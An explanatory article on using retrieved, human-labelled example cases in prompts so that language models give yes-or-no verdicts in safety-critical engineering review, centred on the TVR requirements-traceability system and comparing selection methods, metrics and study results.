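# Retrieved, human-labelled examples for yes-or-no LLM verdicts in safety-critical engineering review

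## What retrieved example cases are and how they enter a review

In engineering review, people check requirements, designs, code and compliance records and must decide whether each item is fit to pass. Much of this work consists of answering yes-or-no questions, and engineering teams now put some of those questions to large language models, programs that continue the text they are given. One way to improve the answers is to show the model similar questions that people have already answered. A search program finds the closest matches in a store of these questions and places them, with their answers, before the new question.

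The electronic modules in a car send each other messages at regular intervals, and a module that stops receiving an expected message has to record a fault code. A stakeholder requirement, which sets down what carmakers, mechanics or regulators need, might be that module M shall set the fault code to "Present" when the trigger condition is "RUN" and M does not receive message 1 for a certain number of cycles. This is linked to a system requirement, which is written almost like program code: if the component is enabled and message 1, message 2 or any of several others is missing, the lost-communication flag for module M becomes true. The reviewer has to decide whether the system requirement covers the stakeholder requirement. The answer is yes, because message 1 is on the list. If message 1 were removed from the list, the answer would be no, although the two requirements would look almost unchanged.

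Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) give this example in *TVR*, with invented names replacing a company's confidential ones. Their system, TVR (Traceability Validation and Recovery), checks such links in automotive requirements. The faults are ordinary. A service bulletin from the carmaker FCA US (2023) concerns a car with two driver-assistance warnings on the dashboard and no working adaptive cruise control. The technician had found a code for lost communication with the body control module.

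A link between requirements can become invalid when a stakeholder requirement changes and nobody updates the system requirement below it, or when someone deletes or merges a requirement and leaves the old link in place. An engineer can also pick the wrong item from a long list in which the message names differ by a few characters. In the project behind TVR, 2,132 links connected 1,320 stakeholder requirements to just 48 system requirements, and 219 of the links, about one in ten, were invalid. The company spent several weeks a year checking them by hand.

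After a wrong "no", an engineer checks a link that was fine, but after a wrong "yes", quite possibly nobody checks. If the system requirement leaves out message 1, nothing at the lower levels obliges the module to react when that message is missing, tests written from the system requirement will not check for it, and the driver may get no warning. Niu and colleagues cite NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a $327 million spacecraft lost because the mission directives called for SI units while a supporting program produced imperial ones, and nobody traced the mismatch from end to end. According to *Software Traceability in the Automotive Domain*, car-industry safety standards require proof that engineers specified the safety requirements, considered them in the design and validated them in tests. NASA's software engineering handbook states that two-way links also make people less likely to misinterpret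 a requirement as they refine it.

### Prompts and demonstrations

A prompt is the text that a model receives. The simplest prompt for the lost-message question contains an instruction and the two requirements, which is called zero-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contrasts this with one-shot and few-shot prompting, where the prompt also contains one or several worked examples, called demonstrations. Brown, Mann and colleagues use the term in-context learning for the way a model adapts to what is in its prompt. The adaptation lasts only while the prompt is present, because it doesn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets.

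The engineers in this project answer yes to the lost-message question because, for them, coverage depends only on the message or signal. A strict reader could fairly answer no, since the stakeholder requirement also mentions a trigger condition, a reference document and an action to take, and the system requirement repeats hardly any of that. TVR's instruction states the engineers' rule, and its demonstrations apply the rule to pairs similar to the new one. These demonstrations can make the rule's application clearer than an instruction alone.

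Early users of in-context learning wrote or picked a handful of demonstrations and reused them for every question. These are fixed examples. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, survey the alternative, which is to fetch a fresh set for each question. In their notation a demonstration is a pair $d_i = (q_i, a_i)$, a past question with its answer. A retriever selects $d_1, \ldots, d_k$ from a store of such pairs, and the model receives

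$$q_1\,a_1 \;\ldots\; q_k\,a_k\; q_*$$

where $q_*$ is the new question and the model has to supply the missing $a_*$. With fixed examples the first $k$ pairs never change. With retrieval they depend on $q_*$.

### One case through the pipeline

The pipeline starts with a case database. A case is one item under review and the question about it. Here, the item is a pair of linked requirements and the question is about coverage. A labelled case also includes the yes-or-no answer that human reviewers agreed on. Two of the researchers labelled the cases for TVR. They studied the company's guidelines, practised on 100 links, and asked the system engineers about the ones they doubted. Each then reviewed all 2,132 links separately before they resolved their differences.

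Now the lost-message pair arrives. TVR joins the two requirement texts into one and converts the result into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar texts get similar numbers. Every labelled case already has an embedding of its own, so the search amounts to finding the nearest ones. TVR takes the k nearest valid links and the k nearest invalid ones, which means that with k at 3 the model sees six demonstrations, and always some of each label. (Other systems count k over the whole set.)

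The program then assembles the prompt, which begins with an instruction to check whether the system requirement correctly covers the message or signal in the stakeholder requirement and to disregard the rest. The retrieved pairs and their labels come next, followed by the new pair, with tags marking where each text begins and ends. The prompt also restricts the model to a one-word verdict, "Yes" or "No". An engineer who wants reasons can remove this restriction. In the unrestricted sample output that Niu and colleagues print, the model identifies the key message, searches the system requirement for it, does not find it and answers no.

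Last, a person acts on the verdict. After a "no", an engineer opens the pair and either repairs the link or overrules the model. A team has to decide in advance what happens after a "yes", which is less obvious, because a wrong "yes" can let a bad link through. Once an engineer has confirmed a verdict, the pair can go into the database as a new labelled case, without retraining. The published TVR work does not cover this last stage. The researchers ran the system on links whose labels they already had and presented the results at a project meeting with the company, where two engineers gave their views.

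### The difference from document retrieval

Niu and colleagues call TVR a form of retrieval-augmented generation, though the name can mislead. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) used the term for a system that searched 21 million short Wikipedia passages and gave the best matches to a language model. The system was meant for tasks that a person could not do without looking something up. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise describes retrieval as adding outside knowledge that the input may lack.

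The prompt for the lost-message question already contains both requirements in full, and no manual or encyclopedia would help. The model lacks the local reading of "covers", which past decisions supply. Niu and colleagues make this distinction. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) also make it in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, where they retrieve annotated accident reports as demonstrations but take facts only from the report under analysis.

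A system can need both document passages and example decisions. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) built a compliance checker for a large professional services firm. For each control, such as whether a company's incident procedures assign roles to staff, it uses ordinary document retrieval to find relevant passages in the company's documents. When a supplier met a control only through its cloud provider, the firm's analysts counted the supplier as compliant but the model did not. No passage in the supplier's files could have settled this, because it depended on what the analysts accept as compliance. Roman and colleagues therefore added examples of how the analysts decide, which they chose by hand instead of retrieving them for each control.

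A reviewer who doubts a retrieved document can compare it with its source, but checking the label on a retrieved case means consulting the engineers' guidelines or the engineers themselves. If the label is wrong, the prompt contains a false precedent. Even a correctly labelled case is never evidence about the new one. Whether another system requirement covered message 7 last year has no bearing on whether this one covers message 1, so a model that copies the label of the most similar case has not reviewed the new requirement.

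### Misses, false alarms and the usual scores

A miss is a defective item that the model passes as acceptable. A false alarm is a sound item that it flags as defective. Suppose a model reviews 100 links, of which 90 are sound and 10 defective (the numbers are invented, though the proportions are close to those in TVR's data):

| Model's verdict | Sound links (90) | Defective links (10) |
|---|---|---|
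| Yes, covered | 87 correct passes | 4 misses |
| No, not covered | 3 false alarms | 6 correct flags |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 93%. This makes the model look better than it is, because a program that answered "yes" to everything would score 90% and catch no defects. The miss rate, the share of defective items the model missed, is 40%.

Precision is the share of the model's verdicts for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the items in that class that the model finds. For the sound links, precision is 87 out of 91 and recall is 87 out of 90. For the defective links, precision is 6 out of 9 and recall is 6 out of 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 96% for the sound links and 63% for the defective ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 80%. It gives the rare class the same weight as the common one,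 so a model can't inflate it as easily by answering yes.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of judgements agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. It is about 0.59 between the model and the engineers in the table. Researchers often use it to check whether people agree before treating their labels as correct. The two annotators of TVR's links reached about 0.96 before discussing their differences, and *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports 0.83 for a similar judgement about whether trace links were valid.

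Papers differ on which class they call "positive", so a reader who compares them without checking can mistake a miss, which is dangerous, for a false alarm, which is only a nuisance. In TVR the positive class is the valid link, so a false positive is an invalid link that the model accepted, which is a miss. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of automatic bug warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent, a false positive is a warning about code that has nothing wrong with it, which is a false alarm. Recall also differs. TVR's basic formula counts the valid links that the model recognised, while the final recall figure from Roman and colleagues counts the compliance failures that the model caught.

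### Kinds of review

Most research on language models as judges of software concerns generated code. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies up to August 2025, 27 of them on judging generated code and only four on requirements, user stories or specifications. One of the four is about whether a system specification fulfils its requirements, which is close to the lost-message question.

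The method fits most directly in requirements traceability, the practice of keeping links from each requirement to the designs and tests that depend on it. Besides TVR, one example is *TraceLLM*, in which Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) had models judge candidate links as true or false on four public datasets, including aerospace and healthcare material. They set aside part of each dataset as a source of demonstrations and compared several ways of choosing them. They expect human analysts to review the model's proposed links.

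The next closest work is on compliance checking, where Roman and colleagues use Pass or Fail verdicts. Work on software vulnerabilities is less closely related. In *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Trad and Chehab (2025) retrieve labelled pieces of code that resemble the code being examined, much as TVR does with requirements. But their model is told that the code is vulnerable and only has to choose the weakness from a list of four. They left flawless code out of the data, so the experiment cannot show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

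Accident-report analysis is even further from yes-or-no engineering review. Nanyonga and colleagues place four retrieved, annotated reports in the prompt and ask a small model to extract hazards, human factors, consequences and the relations between them from accounts of American aviation accidents. The output is a structured list with no verdict. Their comparison of retrieved with fixed examples is still useful because both prompts contain four examples and differ only in how the examples were chosen.

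## How similar past cases are found and chosen

To find similar past cases, Niu and colleagues chose to compare the joined text of the stakeholder requirement and the system requirement. A past case therefore ranks high only if both of its requirements resemble those in the new case. Searching with the stakeholder requirement alone would return past cases about similar faults, whatever their system requirements looked like.

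### From text to a ranked list

An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Niu and colleagues used Titan, an Amazon embedding model, because it was the only one the company offered them. They doubted that a different embedding model would change much, since the retriever only picks the examples and the language model still gives the verdict, but they had no second one to check this with.

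Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths, so only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. If embeddings had only three numbers and the new case was (2, 1, 0), a past case at (4, 2, 1) would score 0.98 and one at (0, 1, 3) would score 0.14.

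Niu and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows. If every arrow has length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so both measures rank the cases in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the arrows have different lengths. In trials with $k$ from 1 to 8, TVR did best with cosine similarity and $k = 3$.

The program keeps the embeddings of the labelled cases in an index, a data structure built for fast search. It scores a new case against the index, sorts the results, and takes the first k as the top-k list. TVR uses FAISS, a free search library from Facebook's research group. In its tests, TVR searched 2,131 other cases for each new one, few enough to compare one by one. For much larger databases, an index can skip most of the comparisons, but it then occasionally misses a near neighbour.

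To add a newly confirmed case, a team computes one embedding and appends it to the database. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a team that changes its embedding model has to embed the whole database again.

An older method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), needs no trained model at all. It gives each text a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary. The number for word $t$ in text $d$ is

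$$w_{t,d}=\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}\times\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\mathrm{df}_t$ is the number of texts that contain the word. In a collection of 2,000 requirements, a word like "shall" that occurs in all of them gets a weight of log 1, which is zero. A message name that occurs once in a text, and in 20 texts overall, gets log 100, or about 4.6. The program then compares these lists by cosine similarity as before.

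TF-IDF treats "absent" and "missing" as unrelated words, while a good embedding model puts them close together. But TF-IDF gives a lot of weight to an exact match on a rare name, and rare names matter in engineering text.

### Taking the same number from each label

TVR does not use a single top-k list but one for each label, which gives 2k demonstrations. Suppose the database holds six labelled cases that are at all similar to the new one, and there is room for four (the similarities are made up):

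| Past case | Reviewers' label | Similarity | In a plain top four? | In two per label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | acceptable | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| B | acceptable | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| C | acceptable | 0.90 | yes | no |
| D | acceptable | 0.88 | yes | no |
| E | defective | 0.84 | no | yes |
| F | defective | 0.61 | no | yes |

Reviewers accepted all four of the most similar cases, A to D, so the prompt gives the model no example of a defective one. C and D probably add little to A and B, while E, a fairly close case that reviewers rejected, is left out. Choosing two cases per label includes E, but it also includes F, which is barely related to the new case and may have been rejected for a reason that doesn't apply to it. TVR would still include F because it sets no minimum similarity. A team could add a cut-off and accept three demonstrations instead of four, or set k to 1 and show only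 A and E.

Only about one link in ten is invalid in TVR's data, so plain lists like this would be common. If the invalid links were scattered at random, the six nearest neighbours of a new case would all be valid about half the time. Real defects tend to cluster, so some prompts would contain several invalid links and many would contain none.

As a side effect, the per-label rule puts as many invalid links as valid ones in the prompt, although invalid links are rare in the project. Niu and colleagues compared values of k and two distance measures but did not compare the per-label rule with a plain top-k list, so it is unknown how much of TVR's success comes from the rule.

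### Diversity, uncertainty and label balance

Similarity to the new case is only one possible criterion. Alturayeif and colleagues wrote out several in a common notation and tested them. Let $\phi(d)$ be the embedding of a labelled case $d$, let $q$ be the new case and let $S$ be the set of demonstrations. Similarity selection looks for the set that maximises

$$\sum_{d\in S}\cos(\phi(q),\phi(d))$$

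which simply means taking the top of the sorted list. Diversity selection looks for cases that differ from one another as much as possible, and maximises

$$\sum_{d_i\in S}\;\sum_{d_j\in S,\;j\neq i}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(d_i),\phi(d_j))\bigr)$$

The program aims to choose six cases that cover a wide range of situations instead of a group of similar ones. There are more than ten trillion ways to choose six cases from 466, too many to check, so it starts with the two least similar cases and repeatedly adds the case with the lowest total similarity to those already chosen.

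Uncertainty selection picks the labelled cases where the model gives the lowest probability, $P(y^*\mid d)$, to the label recorded as correct, $y^*$. The model gets these cases wrong or nearly wrong, and the hope is that including their answers in the prompt will correct it. However, a mislabelled case also scores low when the model is right, so labelling errors in the database would be overrepresented in the prompt.

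Only similarity selection retrieves examples for each new case $q$. The formulas for diversity and uncertainty do not include $q$, so a program that follows them selects one set and uses it for every case. Those examples are therefore fixed, though chosen with more care than random ones.

A team can require label balance with any of these strategies. If there are $k$ demonstrations in total and $|Y|$ possible labels, each label gets about $k/|Y|$ demonstrations. TVR combines similarity selection with label balance, but its $k$ is the number of demonstrations per label. Alturayeif and colleagues found that balance helped with every strategy, number of demonstrations and dataset they tried, and they reported only the balanced results in their comparison.

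They ran it on CM1, a dataset from a NASA scientific instrument with 22 requirements and 53 design elements. That makes 1,166 possible pairs, of which 45 are true links. They set aside 40% of the pairs as a source of demonstrations, used 20% to develop the prompt and tested on the remaining 40%, which works out at about 18 true links. The model was GPT-4o mini. They scored it by F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

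$$F_2=\frac{5\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{4\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

| Demonstrations in total | Random | Diversity | Similarity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Zero-shot prompting, which uses no demonstrations, scored 0.57. Alturayeif and colleagues recommend selecting two demonstrations for diversity, which scored 0.68, a statistically significant improvement over random choice. But the two balanced demonstrations are one true link and one false link, so that score depends on a single pair of examples. Repeating the run many times measures how consistent the model is with that pair, but doesn't test whether another diverse pair would do as well. With four or six demonstrations, selecting for diversity scored lower than zero-shot prompting.

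The choice of F2 also matters. With two demonstrations, the diversity prompt found about 15 of the 18 true links and the similarity prompt found 8. By the reported precision, the diversity prompt also accepted around 22 false links, against about 8 for similarity. Someone who wants a list of candidate links for people to check will prefer diversity, and this is what Alturayeif and colleagues had in mind. In a review like TVR's, where the dangerous error is to accept an invalid link, similarity did better. (The proportions are far apart, though. About 96% of the pairs in CM1 are false, against 10% of the links in TVR.)

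Tests on three other datasets compared only two demonstrations chosen for diversity, two chosen at random, and zero-shot prompting. For matching use cases to test cases in a healthcare system, diversity scored 0.83 and zero-shot 0.79. For matching requirements to American health-privacy regulations, the scores were 0.69 and 0.62. Zero-shot scored higher for matching use cases to interaction diagrams, at 0.88 against 0.82, but that test set had only about ten true links, of which zero-shot found nine and diversity eight. Random pairs scored lowest on all three datasets.

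### Retrieved against random examples

On CM1, TVR's rule did no better than random choice, but other work has found large gains from retrieval. In *SVA-ICL*, Gao, Chen and Zhang (2025) had DeepSeek-V2 rate 1,208 security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code as low, medium, high or critical. The examples came from 9,656 rated vulnerabilities. Accuracy was 61.75% with four random examples in the prompt and 77.07% with four similar ones. The task has four possible answers rather than yes or no, but the retrieval works the same way.

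Each vulnerability comes with a piece of code and a written description, and the program compares both. It begins with embeddings of the code, which give a list of candidates. It then scores each candidate's code on how many tokens it shares with the new code and how closely its structure matches, scores the description separately for meaning, and combines the results:

$$\text{Sim}=0.7\times\text{CodeSim}+0.3\times\text{TextSim}$$

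Accuracy was 74.25% with the code score alone but 46.77% with the description score alone, which is well below what random examples achieved. Gao and colleagues conclude that descriptions alone select poor examples. Giving the code a weight of only 10% raised accuracy back to 75.99%. A change in ranking alone can hardly explain so large a jump, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The safer lesson is that a team should test which parts of a case to compare, since the most readable part may not be the most useful.

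Accuracy also rose with the similarity of the examples, from 73.37% on vulnerabilities whose examples had an average similarity below 0.2 to 81.05% where the average was at least 0.5. Only 120 of the 1,208 vulnerabilities were in the higher group. Some of the gain may come from near-duplicates, because Gao and colleagues split the data at random within each severity level. Functions from the same project, or even the same vulnerability, could therefore appear in both the test set and the examples. A review team may have such near-duplicates too, but it cannot count on them when a new project starts.

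*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, compared choosing examples at random with retrieving them by TF-IDF or embeddings. Seven models judged whether a software requirement was functional (describing what the system does) or non-functional (setting a quality such as speed or security). Examples came from each class in turn to keep the prompt balanced. TF-IDF gave the best results for six of the seven models. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, did best with random examples and handled long prompts badly. A second, larger dataset gave similar results.

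The embeddings in this comparison came from SimCSE, a general-purpose sentence model. Non-functional requirements often contain telltale words such as "seconds", "encrypted" or "available", which may be why counting words worked so well. Tang and colleagues tried eight numbers of examples for each method and compared the best scores, all on one split of the data. A narrow lead for one method could therefore be luck.

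Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, found the opposite. They gave seven models remarks from reviews of scientific papers and asked whether each remark was "lazy thinking", meaning that it dismissed the paper on superficial grounds, and if so of what kind. They compared fixed random examples with examples retrieved using BM25 (a word-counting method related to TF-IDF), embeddings, or Vote-k (which uses a penalty to avoid repeated choices). The fixed random examples did best. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that the models took the format of the answer from the examples rather than learning the task. If so, almost any example would do, and there would be no need to search for the best one.

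The experiments differ in too many ways for a single cause to explain the disagreement, but the most important is probably how often similar cases share an answer. Two pieces of code with the same kind of memory error will often have similar severity, and two requirements about response time are both non-functional. But two reviewers can call a paper "not very novel" in almost the same words, and only one of them may back it up with references. Retrieval by wording then finds remarks on the same topic, even though their labels depend on something else, such as whether the reviewer gave references.

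The labels in the peer-review study were also less certain. Its annotators reached a kappa of 0.52 in the round that supplied the test remarks, against 0.96 for TVR's links. When people disagree this much, the label on the nearest example may depend on who judged it. The study was also small. It had 50 test remarks, so each counted for two percentage points, and its examples came from earlier rounds that had covered only 50 others. The embeddings came from GPT2-XL, which was built to generate text rather than compare it. With a single retrieved example, the prompt contained no example of the opposite label.

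A shortage of close examples may explain the result on CM1. Its demonstration pool held only about 18 true links, so even the most similar one could be quite different from the new pair. TVR had over 1,900 valid links, all following a few patterns. All these experiments used models from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models may need less help from examples, and the gap between retrieved and random examples may have narrowed or shifted.

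### When similar wording has opposite answers

TVR's cases follow a few patterns, so similar ones are easy to find, but the correct answer often depends on one name. For example, two system requirements might each contain 50 different words and be identical except that the first lists message 1 and the second lists message 9. For a stakeholder requirement about message 1, the correct answer is yes for the first and no for the second. If every word has equal weight, the cosine similarity of the two texts is 49/50, or 0.98. TF-IDF gives rare words more weight, so it separates the texts better when the names are rare. If each name weighs five times as much as an ordinary word, the similarity drops to 49/74, or 0.66. An embedding model has no such weighting rule, and one trained on ordinary text probably captures little about an invented signal name.

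Niu and colleagues tested whether similarity alone was enough to review links between stakeholder and system requirements. They scored how similar the two requirements in each link were and accepted the link if the score was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on the same data, which favours the method. Even so, it caught only 12% of the invalid links with TF-IDF and 20% with Sentence-BERT, a sentence-embedding model.

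Near-identical wording can be useful in a demonstration. If the prompt contains an accepted pair and a rejected pair that differ only in a message name, the model has a clear example of what decides the answer. The per-label rule makes such a contrast more likely because it always searches for the nearest rejected case, but it can't guarantee one. The rejected case with the closest wording may have failed for another reason, such as being linked to the wrong type of fault. A plain top-k list is riskier, since every close match might have the same label and the new case might be the exception.

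One remedy is to match on structured fields before comparing the wording. TVR already does something like this for a different task, finding links that engineers forgot to make. The project has about 61,000 unlinked pairs of stakeholder and system requirements. The program keeps only pairs about the same type of fault (30,598), then those where both requirements set the fault code or both clear it (14,494), then those that share at least one message (1,919). Only these 1,919 pairs go to the language model.

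A team could use these filters to choose demonstrations, though Niu and colleagues did not. The program would look for labelled cases with the same fault type and condition, then rank them by embedding or TF-IDF similarity. The team might replace the names with placeholders before computing similarity, so that the ranking reflects the pattern of the requirement, and then look for a rejected case where the name is missing from the list. It could also score each field separately and combine the weighted scores, as Gao and colleagues did with code and descriptions.

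Some indirect evidence supports matching first. TVR passed more invalid links when it had to take examples from other wording patterns. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) describes a similar finding from search engine research. McKechnie and colleagues had a small Llama model judge whether documents were relevant to a query, and compared seven ways of choosing examples. They recommended taking examples from earlier judgements on the same query. Saha and colleagues did not do this in their own experiments because it requires people to judge some documents for every query beforehand.

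The closest equivalent in TVR would be to take examples from the same system requirement. On average, each system requirement has about 44 links, of which fewer than five are invalid. Some may have no invalid links, in which case the program has to widen its search to other system requirements of the same type.

The filter also has to match requirements on the right message. A stakeholder requirement can mention one message, such as "RUN", in its trigger condition and another whose loss it is about. TVR's filter counts either one as a shared message. In the test on forgotten links, the model proposed 502 links and got 73 wrong, all because it found the trigger message in both requirements and treated that as coverage. A filter that made the same mistake would select demonstrations about the wrong message, however similar their wording.

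## How the examples in the prompt change the verdict

Suppose the search has worked and the prompt places six labelled pairs, three valid and three invalid, above the lost-message question. The model could learn from them that the answer must be a single word, "Yes" or "No". If the message names match in every valid pair while the trigger conditions often differ, it could infer that the names matter more. A valid and an invalid pair that differ in only one name could show it which differences the engineers reject. The model could also simply copy the label of the pair most similar to the new one.

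All of these lead to the same verdict on an easy case. The verdicts can differ when someone has deleted message 1 from the list, because a model that repeats the nearest label may then pass the defective link.

### What models learn from demonstrations

Researchers began to separate these effects with GPT-3, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that the choice of examples made a real difference to GPT-3's accuracy, and retrieving the input's nearest neighbours became the usual way to choose them. In the same year, Min and colleagues found that the mix of labels in the prompt affected the answers more than whether the labels were right. This suggested that models learned the format and the range of answers from the examples, but little about how to answer. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context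 Learning* (2025) defines two biases that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. Majority-label bias is a lean towards the most frequent label in the examples, and recency bias is a lean towards the labels at the end.

Larger models follow the labels in the examples more closely. Tang and colleagues cite research in which large models adopted labels that contradicted their training and small models could not. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the same limit in small models given examples with swapped labels, such as negative reviews labelled "positive". TVR's engineers use "covers" in a narrower sense than most people do, so a small model may keep applying the ordinary sense whatever the examples show. A large model is more likely to adopt the engineers' sense, but also more likely to follow a mistaken label.

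A run of correct verdicts doesn't prove that the model has found the rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MIRAGE, in which models answered new examples correctly but couldn't recover the rule behind them. Models can also pick up accidental patterns. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) examines one, in which a model associates a label with text length. If the invalid pairs in a prompt happen to have short message lists, the model may start to reject short lists.

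In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do more than count the labels in their examples. They used 19 datasets of table rows from fields such as healthcare and finance. For each new row, they retrieved the eight most similar labelled rows and gave them to four open models. They compared the models' answers with a vote of the same eight labels, weighted by similarity. The vote was right 85.50% of the time, and the best model, Gemma3-27B, was right 85.26% of the time. The other three models did significantly worse than the vote.

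The models improved on a vote among the retrieved labels mainly when those labels were evenly mixed. When no label had more than four of the eight rows, three of the four models beat the vote, with Gemma3-27B ahead by 3.6 points. When five to seven rows agreed, the vote did better on average than every model. When the labels were mixed but the retrieved rows were distant from the case being judged, all four models did worse than the vote.

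TVR uses three examples per label, so a majority vote among them always ties and the model has to read the requirements. According to Wang and colleagues' results, a model is most useful in this situation, as long as the examples are close matches. Requirements also contain more information than table rows, and a vote can't check whether message 1 is on a list. But the vote takes almost no computation, so a team could run it alongside the model to see whether the model improves on it.

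### The parts of TVR's prompt

Niu and colleagues' prompt has seven short lines, and the first two state the engineers' rule. Without examples, the models still often focused on the wrong part of a requirement or mistook a difference in wording for a contradiction. The examples help with both problems because they show valid pairs in which one requirement is a sentence and the other is close to program code.

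The line after the examples requires a step-by-step evaluation but allows only "Yes" or "No" as the response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that did best in TVR, had no separate reasoning phase, so it could not work through the steps before giving its one-word reply. A current reasoning model can, so the same prompt may produce quite different results today.

Niu and colleagues also examined the verdicts that TVR got wrong. In most of the valid links it rejected, the model had required the system requirement to cover the trigger condition, the action or the reference document as well as the message. In most of the invalid links it accepted, it had mistaken the message in the trigger condition for the one that mattered. Both errors concern which part of the requirement to check, which the instruction and six examples were supposed to make clear. But when a pair contains several names, a "Yes"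 or "No" under it doesn't show which name determined the answer.

### Attaching the reviewer's reasons

A short reason would show it. Under an invalid pair, the example could add that message 1 is missing from the list and that "RUN" is only the trigger. Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*, using GPT-5.5 on medical and insurance decisions where the grounds for an answer are hard to find in long documents. For each past case, a model read the question and the retrieved passages and wrote a short summary of the relevant evidence, without seeing the answer, so it could not tailor the summary to fit. The example contained this summary in place of the passages, along with the correct label and, where available, the text that experts had marked as decisive. Each prompt contained eight examples, chosen by word overlap.

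| Decision | No examples | Labels and expert evidence | Full method with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance requests (synthetic) | 74.0% | 66.5% (labels only) | 99.5% |
| Insurance appeals | 74.1% | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| Scientific claims | 70.0% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Clinical trial outcomes | 91.2% | 91.5% | 91.4% |

The insurance requests had no expert evidence, so the plain examples showed only a request and its outcome, without the policy text the outcome was based on. GPT-5.5 did worse with those examples than with none. The full method also makes the model summarise the evidence for the new case before it answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the jump to 99.5% came from better examples. A rival method, in which a model writes the explanations after seeing the answers, was slightly to moderately less accurate than the full method on all four datasets.

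TVR's examples already contain both requirements, so they give the model more information than a request and its outcome would. Adding reasons to them could still help with the two errors that Niu and colleagues found. The project has only 219 invalid links, so an engineer could write a one-line reason for each in a few days.

Past cases can also be used to write a rule. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, gave models a search query with one relevant and one irrelevant document and had them write out what counts as relevant. A model then judged other documents by those criteria. On one collection of web searches, its agreement with human judges rose from a kappa of 0.41 with the query alone to 0.46. Criteria based on only the relevant document gave 0.41, and on only the irrelevant one 0.39, so the contrast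 between the two seems to matter. Using more than two or three documents of each kind added little. On an older collection that already had human-written criteria, the same model did clearly better with those (0.56) than with model-written ones (0.44 at most). TVR's engineers already have guidelines, so past cases would help them most by revealing gaps in those guidelines.

Examples that include long reasoning are riskier than those with a one-line reason. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for mathematics and detective stories, worked solutions to similar problems helped less than solutions to the least similar ones. Similar examples did help when the task was to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The difference is probably that problems that look alike can need different methods. In the same way, a rejected link worded like the one under review could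 mislead a model if it had failed for a different reason. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models did worse on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after reading long worked solutions. Accuracy fell by roughly 6–16% with one solution and by up to 35% with three.

### How many examples, and in what order

Tang and colleagues put up to 160 examples in the prompt when asking models to classify requirements as functional or non-functional. On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start.

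TVR did best with six examples, also within the range of 5 to 20. The two tasks differ a lot, so the agreement may be partly due to chance.

One possible explanation for the decline is that retrieval picks the closest matches first, so each further example is less similar to the new case and makes the prompt longer. Similarity drops sooner for the rarer label, so the eighth invalid example in TVR is likely to be much less similar to the new case than the eighth valid one.

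Some models also perform worse simply because the prompt is longer. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models at sorting texts into topics such as business and world news. One model's F1 rose from 0.525 without examples to 0.865 with one, then fell almost to its starting value with eight, apparently because the model had begun to write long responses instead of a label. Llama 4 Scout did best with no examples.

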